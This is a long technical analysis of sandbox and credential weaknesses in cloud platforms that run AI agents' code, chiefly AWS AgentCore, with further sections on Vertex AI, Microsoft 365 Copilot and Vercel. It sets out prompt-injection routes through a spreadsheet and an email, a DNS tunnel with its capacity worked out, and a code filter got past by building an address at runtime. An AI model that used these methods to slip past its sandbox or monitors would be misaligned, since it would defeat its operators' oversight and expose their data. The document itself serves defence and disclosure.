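AgentCore Code Interpreter runs Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and shell commands for an agent and returns the results. Each session gets its own Firecracker microVM. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company whose researchers got past the network limit, praised this isolation and noted that some competing services isolate code less strongly. In a later case, reported in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), two flaws in AWS's Python toolkit let attackers run commands inside the sandbox but not break out of the virtual machine.

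A customer who creates an interpreter chooses how much of the network it can reach. During the preview, the choices were Sandbox and Public, according to AWS's *Resource and session management*. In September 2025, AWS added a third choice, a virtual private cloud (VPC), which is a private network inside AWS that the customer configures (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, Browser, and Code Interpreter add support for VPC*, 2025).

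| Mode | What the code can contact | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The whole internet | Nobody, unless the customer adds controls |
| Sandbox | Nothing external, according to AWS's original description | AWS |
| VPC | Whatever the customer's private network permits | The customer |

Public mode is easy to choose by accident. AWS's current setup instructions, *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter*, include a code example that creates a tool named `myTestSandbox1` in Public mode.

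Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* quotes AWS's documentation as promising "complete isolation with no external network access" in Sandbox mode. AWS's launch post of August 2025, *Introducing the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, offered "fully isolated environments" that would help keep AI-generated code away from external systems. The same post also listed the ability to move files between the sandbox and Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, which implied that the sandbox had some kind of network access.

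### Why names still resolved

Programs find S3's servers by name, so AWS gave the sandbox a DNS resolver. The resolver answered queries for any public domain, although the sandbox needed only S3's names.

AWS did block connections to the addresses that DNS lookups returned. When BeyondTrust first tried to contact a test server from inside the sandbox, the command appeared to fail, but the lookup appeared in the server's log. Sonrai Security also saw a connection fail in its 2025 research and wrote that attempts to reach the internet "will not resolve correctly". But a failed connection does not show whether the lookup before it succeeded.

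AWS's resolver contacts the outside server on the code's behalf, so a firewall that watches only the sandbox's outgoing connections would have nothing to block.

### How a lookup carries data

Sandboxed code can send data out by putting it in a domain name it looks up. If an attacker owns `example.com`, a lookup of `my-secret.example.com` sends them "my-secret", even if that name has no address.

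The answer to a lookup can carry data into the sandbox. An IPv4 address is four numbers from 0 to 255. It doesn't have to belong to a real machine, so an attacker can choose numbers that stand for letters. BeyondTrust used three of the numbers for text and the other to mark whether more text would follow. Code already running in the sandbox collected the text, ran it as a command and sent the output back in further lookups. The researchers could then type commands and read the results as though they had logged in to the machine.

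Each lookup can hold only a little data. DNS limits each part of a name, between one dot and the next, to 63 characters, and BeyondTrust used up to 60. It wrote the data in base64, an encoding with 64 different characters, each of which represents 6 bits. One lookup therefore carries:

60 characters × 6 bits = 360 bits = 45 bytes

In its demonstration, BeyondTrust copied out a 228-byte file containing the names, email addresses, phone numbers and partial social security numbers of three invented customers. Each lookup carries up to 45 bytes, so the file needs six lookups.

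Sending a one-megabyte file would take 22,223 lookups. At an assumed ten lookups per second, that is about 37 minutes, but an AgentCore session lasts 15 minutes by default. A full session could still send about 405 kilobytes, enough for more than 5,000 customer records of the size used in the demonstration. Passwords, access keys and many customer lists would fit within that limit, though a large database would not.

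Data enters the sandbox more slowly than it leaves. Each answer carries three base64 characters, or just over two bytes, so a 12-character command, which becomes 16 characters in base64, needs six answers. This rarely hinders an attacker, because commands are usually much shorter than the data they retrieve.

### Two teams, two routes to the same flaw

BeyondTrust's demonstration began with hidden instructions in a spreadsheet file. An agent read the file into its model's prompt, and the model followed the instructions when it wrote Python code. That code began making DNS lookups and waiting for commands. BeyondTrust notes that a malicious library could have done the same, since the interpreter came with more than 270 third-party packages.

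The stolen customer file was in an S3 bucket that BeyondTrust had set up for the test, and the interpreter's IAM role allowed it to read the file. How much an attacker could access depended heavily on that role, and AWS's default roles were broad. An attacker could have stolen little from an interpreter with no role and no sensitive files.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, started instead from a link it found while examining the microVM's metadata service (Hadad, 2026, *Cracks in the Bedrock*). The link gave temporary access for uploading logs to an AWS-owned S3 bucket. It would be useless if the sandbox could not reach S3, and reaching S3 normally requires a DNS lookup.

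The researchers then tested which lookups would work. An AWS name resolved, as they expected, and so did `google.com`, which is unrelated to AWS. Finally, they looked up a name under a domain whose DNS server they controlled. The query immediately appeared in the server's log, from an Amazon address.

Unit 42 sent its report to AWS in November 2025, four months before BeyondTrust published, so it could not have drawn on BeyondTrust's article. Neither team describes an attack by anyone else. But the two teams found the flaw within three months of each other using different methods, which makes it more likely that others could have too.

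### From report to repair

BeyondTrust published a full timeline of its dealings with AWS.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports that lookups leave the sandbox, with an initial severity score of 8.1 |
| September 2 | AWS confirms that it has received the report |
| September 4 | AWS reproduces the finding |
| October 20 | BeyondTrust submits a working two-way channel, after AWS asked for a fuller demonstration |
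| October 22 | AWS reproduces the channel and acknowledges its impact |
| November 1 | AWS puts a fix into production |
| November 17 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and is working on a more robust one |
| December 23 | AWS decides not to fix the behavior and to change the documentation instead |
| December 30 | AWS scores the finding 7.5 and gives the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop |
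| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| April 15, 2026 | AWS closes the channel |

AWS knew about the lookups when it released AgentCore to all customers. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, dates that release to October 13, 2025, more than five weeks after AWS reproduced the first report. AWS could still have expected a fix soon, and one arrived on November 1.

BeyondTrust's account does not explain the "other factors" behind the withdrawal. An overly strict filter might have broken S3 access for existing customers. That would justify removing it while engineers wrote a better one, but not abandoning the work five weeks later. By then AWS also had Unit 42's report, which it received on November 17, the day it told BeyondTrust about the withdrawal.

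The fix came 30 days after publication and 226 days after the first report. AWS has not publicly linked the fix to the publicity, but the timing suggests that publication changed the company's priorities.

Many pages still say there is no patch, which was accurate in March 2026 but is now out of date. PointGuard AI's *Bedrock Agents Escaped the Sandbox and Shared Each Other’s Memories* says that AWS declined a permanent fix. BeyondTrust added a correction to the top of its article but left the outdated statement in its recommendations and FAQ. AWS runs the service, so customers had no update to install.

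Later tests confirm the repair. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* shows that Sandbox mode resolves S3's name but not Google's. Gebala tested AWS's Frankfurt region on April 26 and found that lookups for Google and GitHub failed. The names of four AWS services still resolved, though the sandbox could connect only to S3. Those lookups should not give an attacker the same channel, because AWS, not the attacker, runs the name servers that receive them.

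Gebala assumed that AWS had made the fix before Unit 42 published on April 7. BeyondTrust dates the fix to April 15. A test on April 26 cannot show which date is right, but BeyondTrust's is better supported because it dealt with AWS directly. Gebala also suggested that Unit 42 might have been describing Public mode. That is unlikely, because Unit 42 found that ordinary connections failed while lookups worked, and Public mode allows both.

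### Whether AWS intended the lookups

AWS said in a statement, which BeyondTrust reproduces, that its services were "operating as expected" and that "DNS resolution is enabled to support successful execution of S3 operations". AWS described the new documentation as a clarification. According to Gebala, there was no CVE because AWS regarded the lookups as documented behavior, not a vulnerability.

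AWS's explanation covers why the sandbox had a resolver, but not why the resolver could look up any domain on the internet. A resolver that answered only for S3 would have served the stated purpose. The April fix supports this, since S3 kept working after AWS blocked public names.

The original wording is harder for AWS to defend. A generous reading of "No external network access" could allow access to S3, which is part of AWS, but not a DNS lookup that reaches an attacker's server. The documentation began to mention lookups only after researchers had reported them, so customers who chose Sandbox mode in 2025 could not have learned of this behavior from AWS's description.

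| Period | AWS's description of Sandbox mode | What the code could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | "complete isolation with no external network access" | Use S3 and look up any public name |
| Between the refusal and the repair | Limited external access, with S3 and the ability to "perform DNS resolution" | Use S3 and look up any public name |
| After the repair | "limited external network access to AWS services", with S3 as the stated use | Use S3 and look up AWS names |

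Unit 42 quotes the middle version. The latest one is in AWS's *Resource management*, which no longer mentions DNS.

AWS's actions also fit poorly with its claim that nothing was wrong. It deployed a fix, promised a better one and gave the finding a severity score in the high range. A company can reasonably decide that fixing a risk would cost too much, but that is different from claiming the product works as expected.

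Once AWS had decided not to repair the sandbox, it was right to correct the description, which helped people choosing a mode for the first time. But existing customers had made their choices based on the old wording, and they had little reason to reread a settings page, just as Claude Code's users had little reason to check a library's repository for silent fixes. Unit 42 observed that customers often gave sandboxed interpreters powerful IAM roles that they would never have given to an interpreter in Public mode. For these customers, the inaccurate description had increased the amount of data at risk.

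### What S3 access still allows

The repair closed the DNS channel, but S3 provides another. Sonrai Security found that code in Sandbox mode could read from and write to buckets in other organizations' AWS accounts. An attacker can therefore create a bucket and have the sandboxed code upload stolen files to it. Sonrai built a two-way channel this way and found it much easier than using DNS. S3 also accepts whole files, so the attacker does not have to split them into 45-byte pieces.

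Sonrai Security does not call this a vulnerability, because AWS had documented S3 access from the start. AWS can't know which buckets a customer's code needs, and restricting access now could break existing products. But code that is allowed to reach S3 can also reach buckets that don't belong to the customer, just as code in Claude Cowork could upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

Gebala's recommended defense is to limit the interpreter's IAM role. A narrower role reduces what hostile code can read from the customer's buckets, but it doesn't prevent uploads, because Sonrai Security's code needed no role to use a public bucket. The code could also use a private bucket if the attacker supplied a pre-signed link, which is a web address with temporary permission built in. A spreadsheet the user had uploaded directly to the interpreter would still be at risk.

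AWS now offers a compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, that fails any customer-created interpreter in Public or Sandbox mode. It treats only VPC mode as private.

### What VPC mode leaves to the customer

AWS recommended VPC mode to both research teams for "complete network isolation". VPC mode provides this only after considerable setup by the customer, who supplies the private network and decides which connections it permits. For isolation, the customer leaves out the internet gateway, which would connect the network to the internet. The customer also adds a VPC endpoint, a private connection to a particular AWS service, for each service the code needs.

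None of these settings controls name lookups, which a VPC's AWS resolver answers by default, even for public domains. Gebala tested an interpreter in a VPC with no internet gateway or other route to the internet. Connections to Google failed, but `google.com` still resolved. Sandbox mode had behaved the same way before the repair, and AWS recommended VPC mode as the safer choice.

The default was still in place six months later. *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes an October test of a similar private network that Mikhalev had built for a different AI agent. Direct connections to the internet and attempts to use a public resolver failed, but the VPC's own resolver still looked up `example.com` for both the sandboxed program and the machine it ran on.

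Customers can close this gap with Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an AWS service that checks each lookup before the resolver passes it on. In Gebala's test, one rule allowed names under `amazonaws.com` and another blocked everything else. When he reran the same code, the lookup for Google failed but AWS's names still resolved. The basic service costs $0.60 per million lookups, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. More likely, customers miss the setting because they review routes and connections, which don't include the resolver.

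DNS Firewall can also block known malicious domains, but an attacker can register a new domain that is not on any list. An allowlist avoids this problem but is harder to maintain for an agent that needs many websites. For such agents, AWS sells a more advanced version of DNS Firewall that tries to detect lookups carrying hidden data.

A network firewall does not replace this check because, as AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* explains, lookups through the VPC's resolver do not follow the path that a network firewall inspects. DNS Firewall, in turn, does not filter queries that a program sends directly to another resolver. A VPC with no route out already blocks those direct queries, but one that permits some internet traffic needs a network firewall as well. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) recommends using both firewalls together for AgentCore.

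Customers must restrict S3 separately. They can attach a VPC endpoint policy that blocks access to buckets outside their own organization. Hostile code then cannot use that endpoint to upload files to an attacker's bucket, even with a pre-signed link. Without such a policy, the S3 channel that Sonrai Security found in Sandbox mode can also exist in VPC mode.

Since April 2026, a team that moves from Sandbox to VPC mode without adding DNS Firewall has therefore reopened a channel that AWS had closed. Teams can check for this by looking up a public name from inside the sandbox. Mikhalev paired each lookup and connection that should fail with one that should succeed, because a sandbox with a broken network would otherwise have passed every test.

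## Credentials and default permissions in cloud agent platforms

Code in AWS's sandbox could use the DNS channel to send out anything it could read, which often included working cloud credentials. An attacker with these credentials can use the agent's permissions from another computer until the credentials expire. The damage depends mostly on how broad those permissions are.

### Why a sandboxed agent holds credentials

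An agent on AgentCore that summarizes a company's sales reports has to fetch the reports from S3, send text to a language model and write a log. Each step uses a separate AWS service that requires permission, so the customer gives the agent an IAM role. The agent gets the role's credentials from the metadata service in its microVM.

AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM" can read these credentials in any network mode. The microVM protects other customers from the agent but does not separate the agent's program from hostile code running beside it. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, a 2026 follow-up to its DNS research, notes that agents must have a role but that customers can create a code interpreter or browser without one, in which case the interpreter has no credentials to steal.

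A sandbox's network limits do not restrict credentials used outside it. In 2025 Sonrai Security tested an interpreter in Sandbox mode that could not reach STS, the AWS service that confirms which identity a set of credentials belongs to. The researchers copied the interpreter's credentials out of the sandbox and used them to contact STS. Any of the role's permissions that the network limits had blocked also became usable.

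### A metadata service that required no token

An attacker can sometimes get credentials without running code in the microVM, by tricking a server into making a request for them. This is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Suppose an agent's application fetches web pages to show previews. If the application doesn't check the address, an attacker can enter the address of the metadata service. The application then fetches it from inside the microVM, where the address works, and displays the agent's credentials in the preview.

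Unit 42 found in 2025 that AgentCore's metadata service could be attacked through server-side request forgery (SSRF). The service answered ordinary GET requests, the kind a browser sends to load a page, without requiring a session token. AWS's general-purpose cloud machines usually require a token by default, so Unit 42 called the AgentCore setting a regression. An attacker would also have needed an SSRF flaw in a customer's agent, and Unit 42 did not show that any agent had one.

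When a token is required, a program must make two requests to get credentials. It first sends a PUT request, a type normally used for uploading, and receives a temporary token. It then asks for the credentials and includes the token in a header, a labeled line sent with the request. A typical SSRF flaw lets the attacker choose a request's address but not its type or headers, so the attacker can't get a token or present one.

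The token requirement does not stop code already running in the microVM, which can make both requests itself. BeyondTrust confirmed this and also found that someone controlling AgentCore's browser tool from outside could change its outgoing requests to satisfy the requirement. Unit 42 did not count the missing token requirement as a vulnerability in a code interpreter, whose purpose is to run arbitrary code.

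AWS changed the default on February 14, 2026, 89 days after Unit 42's report. The change did not cover everything already in use.

| What the customer runs | Metadata requests accepted after the change |
|---|---|
| New agents, in any account | Only requests with a token |
| New browsers and code interpreters, in accounts that had never used AgentCore's microVMs | Only requests with a token |
| Browsers and code interpreters in other accounts | Requests with or without a token |
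| Agents deployed before the change | Requests without a token, until the customer turns them off |

Customers with older agents can turn on a setting, described in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*, that makes an agent's microVM reject requests without a token. But they have to know the setting exists, and an agent deployed in 2025 works the same with or without it.

### A filter that looked for two pieces of text

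AWS had tried to keep interpreter code from reaching the metadata service. When Sonrai Security submitted code to contact the service, AWS refused to run it. The researchers worked out that AWS was rejecting any submission whose text contained either the service's address or part of the path to its data.

Sonrai Security's researchers got past the filter and read the role's credentials. Their code assembled the address from fragments as it ran, so the full address never appeared in the submitted text. The filter had the same weakness as the lists of forbidden commands that ShellSieve tested. Blocking the connection itself would have worked however the code was written, but it would also have cut off the interpreter's legitimate access to S3 unless AWS supplied the credentials another way.

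AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behavior and that customers were responsible for giving interpreters suitable roles. It then published its page on credentials management to clarify the risk. The reply is consistent with how AgentCore works, since the interpreter needs credentials to use S3. However, AWS didn't explain in its reply why it had installed a filter against access that it considered expected. A customer who tried the obvious request and was refused could reasonably have concluded that the credentials were inaccessible.

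Sonrai Security focused mainly on people who already had permission to use an interpreter. Its earlier article, *Sonrai Security's AWS AgentCore*, explains that a customer can give an interpreter its own role, separate from the caller's. A developer who couldn't read a database directly might therefore read it by sending code to an interpreter whose role allowed it. This attacker doesn't need a DNS channel, because the interpreter returns the results.

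### Agent God Mode

An agent can take the same route as that developer if its role lets it call other agents' interpreters. Unit 42 found that AWS's starter toolkit gave agents this permission by default. The toolkit, a command-line program, sets up an agent, its memory store (which holds past conversations), a repository for its container image and an IAM role. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* says the toolkit creates the role automatically if the developer does not name one.

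The automatic role granted several permissions on every matching resource in the customer's AWS account, not just the agent's own. An attacker who took control of one agent could read other agents' memories or plant false entries in them. They could also run code in any interpreter, start any other agent, and download any container image in the account, including images unrelated to AI. Unit 42 named this combination Agent God Mode.

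The permissions were more dangerous together than separately. To read another agent's memory, an attacker needed the memory store's identifier, which is hard to guess. But the role also let the attacker download that agent's container image, which held the agent's source code and a settings file where Unit 42 found the identifier.

Unit 42 demonstrated that an attacker could download the image and recover the identifier. It based its case for the interpreter route on the wording of the role's policy, which is good evidence because AWS enforces the policy as written. The name "God Mode" slightly overstates the problem, since the role did not cover every service in the account and gave no access to other customers' accounts. An attacker's gains depended on what the other agents and interpreters could do.

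AWS supplied this misconfiguration as a default. Unit 42 reported it on November 17, 2025, and AWS responded by adding a warning to its documentation that the roles were for development and testing. AWS also told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system". However, a developer can deploy a working agent with the toolkit without opening the page that contains the warning.

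AWS now recommends a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* similarly warns that the policies this tool creates "grant broad access" and are unsuitable for production. The sample policy in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* is narrower than the role Unit 42 examined and grants no access to memories, interpreters or other agents. But as of December 2026, it still allowed an agent to download images from every repository in the account.

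### Two agents with unequal permissions

Suppose a company deploys two agents, Helpdesk and Payroll, with the toolkit's original default role. Helpdesk answers emails from the public and can read a bucket of help articles. Payroll calculates bonuses with a code interpreter whose own role can read a bucket of salary files. An attacker sends Helpdesk an email with hidden instructions, and Helpdesk follows them.

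| Step | Role that AWS checks | Result under the default role |
|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk tries to read a salary file | Helpdesk's | Refused |
| Helpdesk sends code to Payroll's interpreter | Helpdesk's | Allowed, because the role covers every interpreter |
| The code reads the salary file | The interpreter's | Allowed, because the interpreter needs salary data |
| The interpreter returns the file's contents | None | Helpdesk receives the salaries |

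AWS applied the policies correctly at every step, but Helpdesk still obtained a file that its own role could not read. Helpdesk effectively has its own permissions plus those of everything it can call. AWS advises that an interpreter's role should have "equal or fewer privileges" than whoever can invoke it. Payroll's interpreter can access salaries and Helpdesk cannot, so Helpdesk should not be able to invoke that interpreter.

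The repair is to replace the wildcard in Helpdesk's policy with the identifier of its own interpreter. In AWS's policy format, the new rule looks like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "bedrock-agentcore:StartCodeInterpreterSession",
    "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeCodeInterpreter"
  ],
  "Resource": "<identifier of Helpdesk's own interpreter>"
}
```

AWS refuses any request that no policy allows, so Helpdesk's code can no longer reach Payroll's interpreter, and the attack stops at the second step. But if the company changes only this rule, Helpdesk can still start the Payroll agent and ask it for the salaries, so the other permissions need the same change.

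| Access | Default role | Helpdesk's new role |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreters | All in the account | Helpdesk's own |
| Other agents | All in the account | None |
| Memory stores | All in the account | Helpdesk's own |
| Container images | All in the account | Helpdesk's own |

The new role should also not let Helpdesk create interpreters. BeyondTrust describes an attacker who creates an interpreter and attaches a more powerful role to it, although this requires a separate permission to assign roles. After these changes, an attacker who takes over Helpdesk can still misuse the help articles and Helpdesk's own conversations, which may contain customers' personal details.

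The company can also protect Payroll's resources by attaching access policies to each one. In 2025 Sonrai Security noted that AgentCore did not allow this, but AWS has since added it for agents, gateways and memory stores. Jinno (2026), in *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies*, noticed the option for memory stores in March.

These policies are easy to get wrong. Suppose the company attaches a policy to Payroll's memory store that gives Payroll access and does not mention Helpdesk. According to AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a request succeeds if either the caller's role or the resource's policy allows it and neither denies it. Helpdesk's old default role allows access to every memory store, so Helpdesk can still access Payroll's. To prevent this, the company has to add a rule that explicitly denies everyone except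 Payroll.

AWS's list of supported resources doesn't include code interpreters. For those, Sonrai Security recommends a service control policy, a rule that applies across all of an organization's AWS accounts. The policy can block everyone except a named agent from using a particular interpreter. This would have protected Payroll's interpreter even if nobody had corrected Helpdesk's role.

Staff permissions also need checking. BeyondTrust found that one AWS permission lets a person run commands as root inside an agent's microVM, without involving the model or its safety rules. If the agent accepts callers through IAM, anyone with that permission can read the agent's credentials. AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes the permission, so a company that gives this policy to every developer in effect gives them the permissions of every agent that accepts callers through IAM.

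### Google's default identity for agents

Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine had a similar problem with default permissions. It hosts customers' agents, and each agent acts through a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a test in which researchers deployed a malicious agent, had it request credentials from Google's metadata service, and then used those credentials elsewhere. By default, the credentials gave read access to every storage bucket in the customer's project.

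The researchers controlled the agent from the start, so they did not show how an outsider would take control of one. They suggest that a customer might deploy a ready-made agent from a stranger without knowing what it contains. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an incident database entry dated March 31, uses the word "exploited" for a demonstration by researchers.

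The credentials also worked on some of Google's own systems. Unit 42 downloaded restricted container images that form the core of the service, and could list other images it had not known about. It also found deployment files that named an internal Google storage bucket, but could not open it. Google said separate controls prevented the service agent from changing production images. An attacker could therefore have studied Google's code for weaknesses, but could not have used this route to plant malicious code in other customers' agents.

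Google's access tokens carry scopes, which limit the services a token can be used with. The default scopes were also broad, and included Gmail, Calendar and Drive. A token also needs an IAM permission to open anyone's mail, which Google did not grant by default. Unit 42 still objected because customers could not narrow the scopes. If an administrator later granted a permission too widely, the scopes would not have limited the resulting access.

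Google rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account that has only the permissions the agent needs. It also changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. When the security company XM Cyber reported that users with few permissions could take over Vertex AI's service agents, Google replied that the services were "working as intended" and left the default in place.

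AWS and Google both responded mainly by telling customers to replace the broad default permissions. AWS's defaults came from an optional toolkit, while Google's were part of the hosting service, so a Google customer could receive them without choosing to use such a toolkit.

### Microsoft's sandbox and the access outside it

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, also runs model-written Python in a hosted sandbox. In 2025 the security company Eye Security gained root in the sandbox's container but found that this achieved "absolutely nothing", because the container held no useful files and Microsoft had patched every known way out of it. Microsoft rated the flaw as moderate severity and fixed it.

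A year later, root access in the same kind of sandbox let researchers do much more. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes an attack that began with a malicious document and ended with the attacker sending prompts to the victim's Copilot and reading its full answers. The sandbox had no internet access or working DNS, and attempts to reach the cloud machine's metadata service failed. Rubrik's researchers first gained root because an ordinary account could edit the container's startup script, which ran as root.

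Rubrik's researchers then found a local network service that belonged to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and ran outside the container. The service saved settings under a name chosen by the caller and used that name in a file path without checking it, a coding error known as path traversal. The sandbox's network restrictions had left the connection to this service open, so code in the sandbox could create files elsewhere on the host with root privileges. Rubrik used this to run code on the host.

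The flaw, CVE-2026-32193, has a severity score of 8.8. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that the flaw was in Azure Kubernetes Service, which manages containers, and that Microsoft paid a $48,000 bounty and released a patch in June 2026. It also affected Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, the public product on which Copilot's sandbox runs.

Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* says that Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, isolates each session. The host that Rubrik reached was itself a virtual machine, so the container escape does not necessarily mean that Hyper-V failed.

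Copilot's sandbox contained little of value to an attacker, so Rubrik's attack became serious only when it reached the host and, through it, an assistant signed in as the user. On AgentCore, hostile code can get the role's credentials without escaping the sandbox. Microsoft's design has an advantage because an attacker needs a second serious bug to make the first one useful, although Rubrik did find one.

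Companies that rent Azure's sandboxes can give up some of that advantage. Microsoft says in a feature announcement that sessions running a customer's own container can use a managed identity, Azure's counterpart to an IAM role. InfoQ (2026) reports that customers of a newer Azure product set the managed identity and the egress policy for a whole group of sandboxes. The company in the earlier example would therefore need separate groups for Helpdesk and Payroll to keep them from sharing an identity.

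### Who can repair each fault

| Fault | What the provider can do | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore's metadata service accepted requests without a token | AWS changed the default for new agents | Turn on the token requirement for older agents |
| A text filter failed to protect interpreter credentials | AWS could deliver credentials another way, but kept its design | Narrow the interpreter's role or remove it |
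| The starter toolkit created a broad role | AWS could generate a narrower one, but added a warning | Write a role for each agent |
| Vertex AI's service agent could read every bucket | Google could narrow the default, but revised its documentation | Use a dedicated account |
| The same service agent could read Google's restricted images | Google alone controls that access | Nothing |
| An Azure service wrote files outside the sandbox | Microsoft patched it | Nothing on Microsoft's servers |

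Under AWS's shared responsibility model, AWS is responsible for the microVM's isolation, and the customer is responsible for IAM permissions and any code that runs inside. This is reasonable for a role the customer has written, because AWS cannot know which files a payroll agent needs.

Broad default permissions are harder to justify for a role that AWS's own toolkit wrote. The toolkit had just created the agent, its memory store and its image repository, so it could have limited the role to those three resources. AWS's documentation for the toolkit includes a production example that restricts image downloads to a repository named after the agent. A developer who later needed wider access would have received an error and could have added a permission. With the broad default, nothing fails, so developers have no prompt to reduce the permissions before real users arrive.

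Customers can also keep some credentials out of the sandbox, as Vercel does by adding them at its firewall. For tasks that follow a fixed pattern, Sonrai Security recommends a small function outside the sandbox that the agent calls through a gateway. If Helpdesk needed to check an order's status, the function could accept an order number and return only the status. Hostile code could still look up orders one at a time, but it could not copy the whole order database or use the function's credentials for anything else.

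## Vercel Sandbox and its public bug bounty

Vercel, a cloud company best known for hosting websites, rents sandboxes to developers whose agents need to run code. It keeps credentials out of those sandboxes by storing them on the host and adding them to requests after they leave the virtual machine. In August 2026 Vercel offered up to $1 million to researchers who could break its sandbox. One of them found a flaw in the Linux kernel that let code in a virtual machine read the host's memory. Six weeks after the bounty closed, a security startup published a different way to get data past the firewall, and Vercel did not yet know how to fix it.

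### A microVM with a firewall outside it

A customer's code runs in a Linux container inside its own Firecracker microVM, on a physical server that Vercel rents from AWS. When Vercel (2026) announced the bounty, it said that only the microVM is a security boundary and that the container's separation is a convenience for developers. Vercel assumes an attacker already has root in the container and full control of the guest kernel.

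Claude Cowork's Mac version was weaker on this point, because only the guest's kernel kept hostile code away from the rest of the user's disk. Guest kernels are weak protection. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model found and exploited 948 separate flaws that give an attacker root on Linux, at about $1,280 each. Inside a Vercel guest, such a flaw gives the attacker only the control that Vercel already assumes they have.

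Vercel also enforces the network limits outside the microVM. According to Tuttle's essay, Linux on the host redirects DNS lookups and outgoing TCP connections, which carry most web traffic, through Vercel's firewall. Programs in the sandbox don't need proxy settings, so there are none for hostile code to change.

For most permitted domains, the firewall reads only the unencrypted server name and forwards the rest without decrypting it. Vercel's documentation page *Sandbox firewall* warns that the hostname inside the encrypted request can differ from the one the firewall checked. Exploiting this mismatch is called domain fronting, which Anthropic also listed as a limit of Claude Code's proxy. It works only if the server accepts mismatched names, and many providers reject them. To guard against it, customers can permit only hostnames whose servers host nothing else, or have the firewall decrypt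 requests to a domain and overwrite the hostname inside them.

### What each network policy permits

Customers choose what the firewall permits and can change the policy while the sandbox is running.

| Customer's policy | Permitted connections | Permitted DNS lookups |
|---|---|---|
| No policy set | The whole public internet | Any name |
| "Deny all" | None | None |
| A policy that permits no destinations | None | None |
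| Permitted domains only | Those domains | Names that match the domain rules |
| Permitted address ranges only | Those addresses | Any name |

An empty policy in Vercel Sandbox blocks everything, unlike the empty list in Claude Code. A policy that lists only forbidden addresses also blocks everything, because a denial can only remove access that another rule has granted.

A developer who sets no policy gets the virtual machine's protection but no limit on where data can go. That is half a sandbox by the standard in the title of Tuttle's essay. The default is convenient for installing software, and Vercel documents it clearly. But as with AgentCore's Public mode, nothing prompts the developer to change it when the agent starts handling private data.

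Under a policy that permits only address ranges, code in the sandbox can still look up any domain name on the internet and send data out in the DNS lookups. BeyondTrust found the same gap in AWS's sandbox. A company that permits only the addresses of its own private network might therefore wrongly believe that data cannot leave. Vercel documents this gap and recommends domain rules for customers who also want to restrict lookups.

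Network policies can change during a session, so Vercel suggests opening the network to install packages, closing it before untrusted code runs, and reopening it to deliver results once the user approves. Installing a package can run its author's code, so private files should enter the sandbox only after the network has closed. Otherwise, a malicious package could read them and send them anywhere on the internet. A package can also leave a program running that waits for the network to reopen, so the last step should allow connections only to the destination for the results.

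### How the firewall adds a credential

Suppose an agent turns a company's sales figures into a report and sends it to a reporting service at `api.example.com`, which requires a secret key. To add that key, the firewall has to decrypt the connection. A server proves its identity with a certificate, a digitally signed file, and a program refuses to connect if it does not trust whoever signed it. Vercel therefore creates a signing authority for each sandbox and adds it to the list of authorities the sandbox trusts. The request then travels in four steps.

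1. The agent's program opens an encrypted connection to `api.example.com` and sends the report without a key.
2. The firewall reads the server name and finds a rule that adds a key for this domain.
3. The firewall answers in the server's place, using a certificate that the sandbox trusts, and decrypts the request.
4. It adds the key and sends the request to the real server over a new encrypted connection.

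An attacker who copies every file and setting in the sandbox does not get the key. They can still send false reports while the sandbox is running, because the firewall adds the key to their requests too. The customer can limit this by having the firewall add the key only to certain requests, such as uploads to one path.

That restriction determines only which requests get the company's key. The firewall still lets requests that don't qualify through to `api.example.com`, but without the key. Hostile code could add the attacker's own key and upload the sales figures to the attacker's account at the same service, much as a researcher did with Anthropic's servers in Claude Cowork.

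Vercel's documentation gives two ways to close this gap. The customer can add a final rule that rejects every other request to the domain, or apply the key rule to all requests, so that the firewall replaces any key the program supplies with the customer's own. In the second case, the upload goes to the customer's account, provided the service reads the key from the part of the request that the firewall rewrites.

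This approach also depends on the software outside the sandbox sending each key to the right place. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that let a malicious agent kit send a developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker after the developer had approved the kit once. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

### What Vercel paid researchers to attack

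The bounty ran on HackerOne from August 18 to September 1, 2026. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, told The Stack that he wanted to learn "what frontier models can and cannot do" against real defenses (*vercel puts 1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox*). Vercel paid according to the greatest damage a researcher could demonstrate.

Critical flaws earned $25,000 to $50,000, high-severity flaws $10,000 to $25,000, and lesser flaws $1,000 to $10,000.

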